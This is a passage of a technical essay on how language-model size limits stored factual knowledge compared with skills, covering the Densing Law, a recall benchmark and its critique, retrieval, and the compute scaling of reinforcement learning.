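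It isn't a reliable upper limit either. Collins and colleagues had already measured 3 to 6 bits per parameter, though in recurrent networks, which use the same parameters at several steps. Friedland and Krell's proof adds up the capacities of the separate units and assumes that a network can't exceed the total, which is a strong assumption for units that work together in layers. Their experiments used networks with at most eight hidden units. The results stayed near or below the predicted limits and depended heavily on the optimizer. L-BFGS came fairly close to the limits, while Adam usually couldn't fit the labels at all.

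Capacity figures are more useful when the data have no patterns to exploit. For example, memorizing random ten-digit phone numbers for 100 million people takes about 3.3 billion bits, or 33 per number. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rates, this requires about 1.7 billion parameters if each number appears 1,000 times in training, or 3.3 billion if each appears 100 times. The smaller network takes five times as much compute to train, because it needs half as much per token but ten times as many tokens. Once trained, it takes half as much compute to run. Either network might be suitable, but one with 100 million parameters couldn't hold the list at any rate that researchers have measured.

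The number of bits a network can store is also a poor measure of what it can compute. For example, KataGo's 6-block network has too few layers to process a whole Go board at once, however much those layers can store.

Training also may not use a network's capacity for the right things. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about other invented people, most of whom appeared too rarely to be worth learning. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the extra text reduced the useful knowledge the network stored by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 appearances, the network stored 1.3 times less than it did with 100 appearances and no extra text. They then put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a reliable site. At 100 appearances, this cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The network had the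 same number of parameters, so a shortage of capacity can't explain most of the original loss.

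## Facts and skills in language models of the same size

Studies of many language models have found that, among models of the same size, scores on reasoning, mathematics and programming have risen quickly since 2023, while recall of obscure facts has hardly changed. Similarly, Llama 3 8B improved on Llama 2 7B much more on exam questions than on general knowledge.

### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the first of these trends. They define a model's capability density as

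ρ = N̂ / N

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

They estimated N̂ from two fitted curves, because nobody can train a reference model of every size. For the first curve, they trained six networks with 5 million to 828 million parameters on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, and fitted the Chinchilla formula, without L₀, to the loss on the answers to benchmark questions, including the reasoning steps. The second, an S-shaped curve fitted to larger models, converts that loss into a benchmark score. To find N̂ for any model, they worked backwards from its score through both curves, assuming that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

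Xiao and colleagues applied this measure to 29 open models released since February 2023, using five benchmarks of exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The original Llama had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density to date doubled about every 95 days. The journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. If the trend holds, three and a half months from now a developer will be able to match today's best open model with half as many parameters.

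The exact rate depends on the reference curve. The largest reference network had fewer than a billion parameters, so most effective sizes are extrapolations. An error in α, the exponent for size, also changes the doubling time proportionally, because ln N̂ is proportional to 1/α. If the true exponent were a fifth larger than the fitted one, density would double about every 4.2 months instead of every 3.5.

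*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives a cruder measure that needs no reference curve. Over two years, the top score among open models that could run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, which is equivalent to doubling every 10.7 months. Doubling a score isn't the same as halving the parameters needed for it, so the two rates can't be compared.

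### What raised the density

Xiao and colleagues mainly credit more and better training text. Meta trained the original Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which it had cleaned more carefully. In its announcement, Tsinghua University also credits better architectures and training algorithms.

The original Llama trained on more than the 1 trillion tokens assumed for the reference model, so the amount of text can't explain why its density was so low. The reference networks must have had better text, a better design, or text that happened to suit the benchmarks.

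Longer training may be a large part of why some networks have densities above 1. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter network trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter one trained on 1 trillion. This gives the smaller network a density of 2.9, with no change in the text's quality or the training method. Unlimited fresh text would raise its density to about 7. These figures are rough because they use the loss on ordinary text instead of benchmark answers, but they suggest that longer training could account for at most three doublings above the reference level, or less than a year of the trend.

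Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, raise the same objection. The law counts parameters instead of compute, so density rises whenever developers use more compute to train small models. That is still progress for a developer who wants a model that is cheap to run, but we can't use the law to determine how much of the improvement needed no extra compute.

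Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they were distilled or pruned from (pruning removes the less important parts of a network). Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its original. They suspect that the smaller models didn't train for long enough, which was also the problem with early distillation of ResNet-18. They didn't compare a distilled model with one of the same size trained without a teacher, so their results don't show that distillation is useless.

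Some of the rise in density may not be real, because Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that developers often include material resembling the benchmarks in their training text, which inflates scores. A model trained on such material would appear denser even if it had learned nothing else.

### A test of obscure facts

In April 2026, Bojie Li of Pine AI published a benchmark that tests only recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has 1,400 questions about facts such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning.

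Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each, using six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into tier 3, for example, if the third model could answer it and the second couldn't. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer. A model's score is its average accuracy over the tiers, with no deduction for wrong answers.

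Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Scores rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The gain was largest for questions of medium difficulty (tier 4), at 30 points. It was 7 points in tier 1, where most models answer correctly, and 2 points in tier 7, where few do.

How often a fact appears in text also matters. Among prominent subjects, models on average knew the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure subjects, the gap was 4 points. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts name a famous bridge but few mention when it opened. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a separate study of scholarly references, reports that recall follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and topic frequency, and that larger models gain mostly on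 rarer topics. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they controlled the frequency of an invented task.

### Why a founding year can't be compressed

If a university could have been founded in any of the last 500 or so years, storing its founding year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. The founding years of 1,000 universities take about 9,000 bits, because knowing 999 of them doesn't reveal the last. A model can use slightly fewer bits by learning that some periods are more likely than others, but it has to store the remaining bits separately for each university.

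A skill is different because one rule covers any number of cases. The ten parameters that add any two ten-digit numbers are an extreme example. Before a network learns the rule, it may use far more parameters than it needs, so better examples or a better training method can reduce the number of parameters the skill takes up. Li argues that the Densing Law describes this kind of reduction but can't apply to facts that follow no rule.

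The argument sets a minimum number of bits per fact, but it doesn't show that models have run out of capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 8 billion parameters could hold more than a billion founding years, not counting the names that go with them. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that more regular knowledge takes up most of this capacity and leaves very little for arbitrary facts. That would explain why models know so few founding years, but the argument is theoretical.

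### The trend at constant size

To find out whether newer models know more for their size, Li fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Doubling the parameters adds about 0.045 to a model's accuracy. If the number of facts stored per parameter also doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at constant size would rise by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 points a year. The actual rise was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033, so it could be zero.

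The result could also reflect a modest improvement. A gain of 0.0013 a month adds up to about 4 points over the 32 months covered, which is nearly what a model gains from twice as many parameters. The top of the interval corresponds to 2.4 doublings, while the Densing Law would predict about nine. A gain equivalent to one doubling would not be surprising, since Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored twice as much when they saw each fact more often.

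Li made the same calculation for four established benchmarks, using scores published by the models' developers:

| Benchmark | Models | Gain per month at constant size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

The science questions also require knowledge, but much of it is in many textbooks, so even a fairly small model can learn it. Newer models seem to be better at applying it. Reasoning at length before answering helped much less with Li's questions, raising scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, and the benefit disappeared in tier 7. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact only if the model has learned it.

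### Total and active parameters

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's set, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameter count explained 41%.

One would expect this if facts are spread across the sub-networks. A model needs the opening date of a particular bridge only when the text is about that bridge, so the parameters that hold the date can stay idle the rest of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments gave similar evidence.

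Li's evidence for this is weaker than the two percentages make it seem. As Sturb and LawrenceC point out, most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. The errors also didn't differ much in the first version of the study, where estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

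### Weaknesses of the evidence

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a preprint by a single author, Li, who directed a coding agent that ran the experiments and wrote the text. In a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC, Li said that the first version had taken about four days, had not been reviewed and was premature.

Sturb and LawrenceC reproduced the study and found two serious problems. The first version deducted points for wrong answers, but its code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised small models' scores. The second problem was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers, often because several researchers shared a name. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, whose real size OpenAI hasn't disclosed, from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version drops the deductions and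 89 of the questions, and estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The flat trend held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC allowed for differences between vendors and between model families, left out the models that had defined the tiers, and tried both ways of scoring. The monthly change always stayed within 0.004 of zero. They conclude that the Densing Law fails for this kind of recall, though they note that Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover facts.

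Li's way of selecting questions probably exaggerates how closely recall follows size. On about 15% of the candidate questions, a smaller model was right and a larger one wrong, and Li dropped these as probably ambiguous. Some may have been good questions that didn't favour larger models. Size also explained 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, which didn't go through this selection, but only ten models had published scores.

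Even with the selected questions, size doesn't determine how much a model knows. An estimate of a model's size based on its score can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. Llama 3.1 70B did as well as a typical model more than three times its size, while Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did as well as a typical model with 18 billion. Training text, fine-tuning and refusals can therefore change a model's score considerably, although these differences haven't produced a clear upward trend in scores.

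Refusals could hide such a trend, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit even if it could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the older model refused 15%. If newer open models also refuse more often, their scores might understate their factual knowledge. But the trend was also close to zero (−0.0010 a month) in the first version of the study, which scored a refusal higher than a wrong answer.

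Leaked questions would instead make newer models look more knowledgeable. There's little sign of this so far, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* page now provides models' responses to individual questions, so later models may train on them. Leaks are a bigger worry for the older benchmarks, where they could explain some of the apparent gain in skill.

The hardest problem is that developers choose what their models learn. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that training on very obscure facts is worthwhile when synthetic text could replace them. If developers have been filtering out trivia and adding mathematics and code, recall would stay flat even in models with room for more facts. Distinguishing this explanation from a capacity limit would require training networks of one size on old and new data mixtures, with the same obscure facts at the same frequencies in both. Until then,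 the trend shows what developers have achieved at constant size, which may be less than the networks could store.

### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to store a fact if it can look it up. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) compared stored knowledge with retrieval in ten models and found that stored knowledge was unreliable for less popular subjects, where retrieval helped.

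More recent results suggest that retrieval makes up for part of the difference in size. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) describes a test with 250 questions about a type of nuclear fusion. Google's Gemma 4 scored 34.7 without retrieval and 48.5 or 49.4 with it, depending on the search system. The larger GPT-5.4 gained little, presumably because it had already learned most of what the search found. Gemma 4 still scored below the four best models, so missing facts weren't its only weakness.

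A small model may also fail to use what the search finds. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that even when the passage contained the right answer, models with up to 7 billion parameters failed to give it 85% to 100% of the time, and they usually ignored the passage. Adding text also made them miss 42% to 64% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The paper concludes that using retrieved text reliably seems to take substantially more than 7 billion parameters.

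That conclusion looks too strong. *LMMR* (2026) reports results for eight small models, all using the same retrieval system, on 7,405 questions that require combining facts from several passages. Granite 4.0 Micro, with 3 billion parameters, gave exactly the expected answer 54% of the time. SmolLM3, also with 3 billion, did so 21% of the time, less often than a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion (36%). Some of the difference may come from the wording of the answers, but SmolLM3 was also far behind on a measure that gives partial credit for matching words. Training can evidently improve the skill of using a passage a great deal without adding parameters.

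*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval came close to larger systems on questions they could answer by citing a source. But larger models still reasoned better on complex or unfamiliar problems.

Researchers have also tried to stop models from memorizing facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a small annotator model that extracts facts about people, places and other entities from the training text and puts them in a database. The language model then learns to query the database instead of storing those facts in its parameters. It stated facts more accurately than ordinary models trained for comparison and did no worse on tests of language understanding. Its queries are text, while a successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026), lets the model learn its own form of query.

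Retrieval saves parameters but takes extra compute for every query. If a question and its answer come to 30 tokens and the retrieved passages to 1,000, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP to process them all, at two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters that has the fact stored in its parameters needs only 4.2 × 10¹², about a quarter as much. The smaller model still takes up far less memory, and its database can include facts too rare for either model to learn.

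## Reinforcement learning on a language model of fixed size

Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the recent gains in mathematics and programming at constant model size. Since late 2024, developers have put much of their new compute into this method, in which an already trained language model attempts problems and a program rewards the correct attempts. It needs very little new text because the model writes its own training examples, as in self-play, and it leaves the number of parameters unchanged.

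### How the training works

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters on worked solutions so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on about 53,000 mathematics problems with known answers.

In each training step, the model gets 48 problems and writes 16 solutions to each. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The training program then works out how each solution did compared with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

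advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 solutions

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. The program rescales the advantages, then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. The adjusted model then attempts the next problems.

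If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. A network with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, so developers pre-train the model first.

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to get little information. A solution can be 14,000 tokens long but earns a single reward, whereas pre-training has a right answer for every token. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips to generate solutions. Even so, reinforcement learning was at first a small part of total compute. They report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

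### What o1 and o3 gained

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained this way, and compared it with the company's earlier GPT-4o. The scores below are percentages for one attempt per question.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 74.4 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6 | 77.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0 | 90.8 |

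The exam questions depend more on knowledge and left less room for improvement. OpenAI didn't give the size of either model, so the gains can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against the compute used to answer. Both show compute on a logarithmic axis without numbers. Accuracy rises fairly steadily on both, so over this range each doubling of compute added a roughly similar number of points. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its next model, o3. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Nat McAleese said this was why o3 did so much better than o1.

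### Longer reasoning as extra compute

Models trained this way also write much more before they answer. Course slides from Stanford (2026) show accuracy and response length rising together during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing an answer 30 times as long takes about as much compute as writing the original answer with a model 30 times as large. Every token also passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation the model can do before it writes the next token. A longer answer eases this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there.

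Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to separate the improvement due to training from the improvement due to writing longer answers. He assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, had started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them to estimate its score with an answer as short as the older model's. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from training at a fixed length, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

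| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier tested the reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, and credited about half the improvement to training and half to longer output. But Ord points out that even with reasoning off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so their method counted some of the benefit of length as a benefit of training. His own result depends on his guess about the starting model. If Anthropic started from something better, the gain from training at a fixed length would be even smaller.

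Ord's split matters a lot for cost, because developers pay for training once and for longer answers every time someone uses the model. It matters less for the question of capacity, because the gain from longer reasoning also depends on training. By Ord's account, the model learned during reinforcement learning how to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. If his assumption about the starting model is right, the network gained 34 points on the hardest MATH problems without getting larger, although most of that gain would disappear if it had to answer briefly.

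### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know how far such gains could go. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, and tested each model every 100 steps on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The share of correct solutions, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and a larger B makes the curve steeper.

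For the 8-billion-parameter model trained with ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, A was 0.61, B was 1.92 and M was 2,542 GPU-hours. Doubling the compute from M takes the model from 50% to 79% of its total gain, and ten times M brings it to 99%.

The longest run used larger batches and lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half and had a ceiling of 0.645. According to that curve, the model had made about 93% of its total possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so the second half added at most 3 percentage points to the model's score.

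The estimated ceiling depends on the assumed shape of the curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to nearly the same data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the rest of the run contradicted this. The shape is harder to determine from shorter runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis and finds that both fit extremely well, because the levelling-off appears only late in training. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute of the fitted data. o1 could therefore have had a ceiling even though OpenAI's charts show a steady rise.

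### What moved the ceiling

Several changes to the training raised the ceiling, A, without adding parameters. The clearest example was using 32-bit numbers in the last layer, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generate solutions and those that adjust parameters use slightly different arithmetic, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training rule depends on the ratio of these probabilities, and the 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch. Someone who had seen only the plateau at 0.52 might have blamed the model's size.

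The loss function mattered too. One common version ignores a token if its probability has already changed too much in the direction of the update. CISPO, the version Khatri and colleagues chose, keeps learning from such tokens but limits their weight, and it reached a clearly higher ceiling. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it:

| Run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (M) |
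|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same model, up to 32,000 tokens per solution | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Same model, batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The margin of error for A was about 0.02 across repeated runs. The longer solutions and larger batches made the model improve more slowly at first, so a short comparison would have favoured the settings with the lower ceiling.

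Other choices, such as how the program averages the loss over solutions and how it rescales the advantages, mainly changed how fast performance improved. Letting the model write new solutions continuously, instead of alternating between writing solutions and updating parameters, also made training much more efficient but had little effect on the ceiling.

The effects don't simply add up. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, nearly all versions reached about the same ceiling. Even the numerical fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test, though it still helped the larger one. So A is the limit for one model with one recipe, one set of problems and one maximum length. In the terms used for other networks, it measures effective capacity, not what the parameters could represent.

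### Larger models and better-trained ones

Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Its ceiling was 0.71, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This suggests the ceiling rises with size, but the models also differed in design and pre-training.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to vary model size and pre-training separately. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and taught them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. They then trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

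The loss at the end of pre-training predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well, with lower losses leading to higher scores. With the largest amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, the rank correlation was −0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. At a fixed number of games, larger models improved slightly faster, but model size had a weaker effect than the number of games.

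The runs were long enough to estimate a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter model. Its ceiling was higher when its loss after pre-training was lower. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. The versions with longer pre-training scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. A plateau in reinforcement learning can therefore come from too little pre-training as well as from too few parameters. Larger models should reach higher scores in any case, because they usually finish pre-training with a lower loss.

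Reinforcement learning helped the chess models less when they had several attempts at a puzzle. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 10% of its attempts. With 16 attempts, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 50%, its score rises by 40 points for a single attempt but by only 19 for 16 attempts. For all but the smallest of the four models, the score for 16 attempts barely changed or fell slightly, and longer pre-training often improved it more.

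On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. Much, but not all, of the gain at constant model size therefore came from making existing skill more reliable.

Shen and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between the training stages. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When they also let model size vary, the best plan increased the model size, the number of games and the share for reinforcement learning together, so none of the three limited performance for long.

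Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, tested whether, with the same budget for reinforcement learning, it is better to train a larger model briefly or a smaller one for longer. They compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the best choice depended on the budget, the type of reward and the test. The study was small, with two solutions per problem and few repeated runs, and it trained only LoRA adapters instead of whole models.

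### The price of further gains

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his calculation and replies to it. On OpenAI's charts, o1's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute for answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. Ord found that o3's training curve was broadly consistent with this.

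Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by allowing longer answers. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, since Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost.

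Khatri and colleagues' curves support this objection. Scores rose more than twice as steeply with their best recipe as with GRPO, an earlier standard method. By their formula, going from a fifth to four fifths of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, where B measures the curve's steepness. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is only about 4 times as much. However, by the same formula, the model's score levels off at 0.61 however much compute is added, and the test problems were similar to the ones used in training.

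Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of longer reasoning falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because developers distil the reasoning of large models into smaller ones. It also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that models below some size probably can't have strong general abilities, however they are trained.

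Falling prices don't contradict Ord's finding that most of Claude's improvement came with longer answers. That finding has held up better than the 10,000-fold estimate, though it covers only one pair of models and the first generation of reasoning training. Ord says the next step is to measure how another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the results at each length, which outsiders can't do with public data.

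### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two models that OpenAI released in 2025 illustrate the choice between size and further training. GPT-4.5 was a very large model with little reinforcement learning. GPT-5, which came out in August, did better on many useful tasks, although Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it was smaller and probably took less compute to train.

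Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. These figures are rough illustrations, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

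GPT-4.5's larger size did improve its performance. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses the Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. But other developers were getting better results for less money. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

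For a developer with GPT-4.5 in 2025, further training was therefore a better use of the next dollar than more parameters. Nobody has published results for a model as large as GPT-4.5 with as much reinforcement learning as GPT-5, so comparing the two doesn't show that size had stopped mattering. The results for Scout and for the chess models suggest that such a model would have done better than either. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't build one because it lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for the necessary experiments, all of which are harder to find for a larger model.

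The advantage of further reinforcement learning also depended on it being a small part of the budget. If pre-training costs $200 million and reinforcement learning $2 million, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as high. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every four months. It concluded in September 2025 that such growth couldn't last much more than a year.

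Its comparison counts only the final training run of each model. OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. The comparison also leaves out any compute that larger models used to write training text for GPT-5, much as the teacher's compute is easy to overlook in distillation.

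Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Nobody appears to have published a compute estimate for GPT-6 or any other closed frontier model of 2026. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether developers have gone back to larger training runs, or how they now divide compute between model size and reinforcement learning.

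## What the cases mean for forecasts based on compute growth

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the growth of total training compute. Since the same amount of compute can produce very different networks, these forecasts depend on assumptions about network size, which forecasters don't always state.

### The 2018 dispute over compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold each year. Training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced only about a sevenfold increase. OpenAI listed algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of progress, and studied compute because it is the easiest to measure.

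The opposing view was that researchers had more compute than they used well, so ideas and engineering were the limit. One piece of evidence was DAWNBench, a Stanford contest to train an ImageNet classifier as quickly and cheaply as possible. The baseline entry took ten days and cost $1,112. Less than a year later, the fastest took 18 minutes and cost $35. Much of the improvement came from more and newer chips, but the time on a single Google chip also fell from 12.5 hours to under 3. The winning teams mostly used known techniques that the standard software lacked. If compute had been scarce, other researchers would presumably have adopted them already.

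The reply was that ImageNet was by then nearly solved, so it was weak evidence about unsolved problems. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 15,000 times as much compute as a large ImageNet classifier from 2015. Compute can be scarce for the hardest current problems even when it is plentiful for older ones.

Others accepted that compute drove progress but doubted that its growth could last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned that growth this fast would soon make the largest experiments unaffordable. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* added that progress should then slow.

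The growth slowed almost as soon as OpenAI described it. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling in the largest known runs between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model, but only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. CSET expected a lasting slowdown because training was expensive and chips were in short supply. But compute kept growing. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that it grew by an average of 4 to 5 times a year from 2010 to 2024.

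Both sides treated compute as a single quantity. Training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and nearly all of the increase went into self-play. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and the larger version of AlphaGo Zero's network had about 46 million, so network size did not increase.

### From compute to useful ability

Forecasting a model's useful ability from compute takes several steps. The developer divides the compute between parameters and training text, and the split determines the loss. Benchmark scores depend on the loss, but not linearly, and they are only a rough guide to the work a model can do.

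METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the last of these with a "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete the software tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that if algorithms don't change, the time horizon grows as C^0.454, where C is training compute.

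Suppose a developer has trained a network with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and now gets ten times the compute. The best split is about 26 billion parameters and 490 billion tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss falls only from 2.16 to 2.04, but by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, the time horizon becomes 2.8 times as long.

Each step can fail. A developer may divide compute badly between model size and training data, as happened with Gopher. Average loss also doesn't show how well a model handles the rare facts and skills for which size seems to matter most, so a forecast could be right about average loss but badly wrong about a particular ability.

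### Loss when the network grows and when it doesn't

At the compute-optimal split, the size term and the data term keep a constant ratio, so they shrink together. Combining that condition with C = 6ND gives

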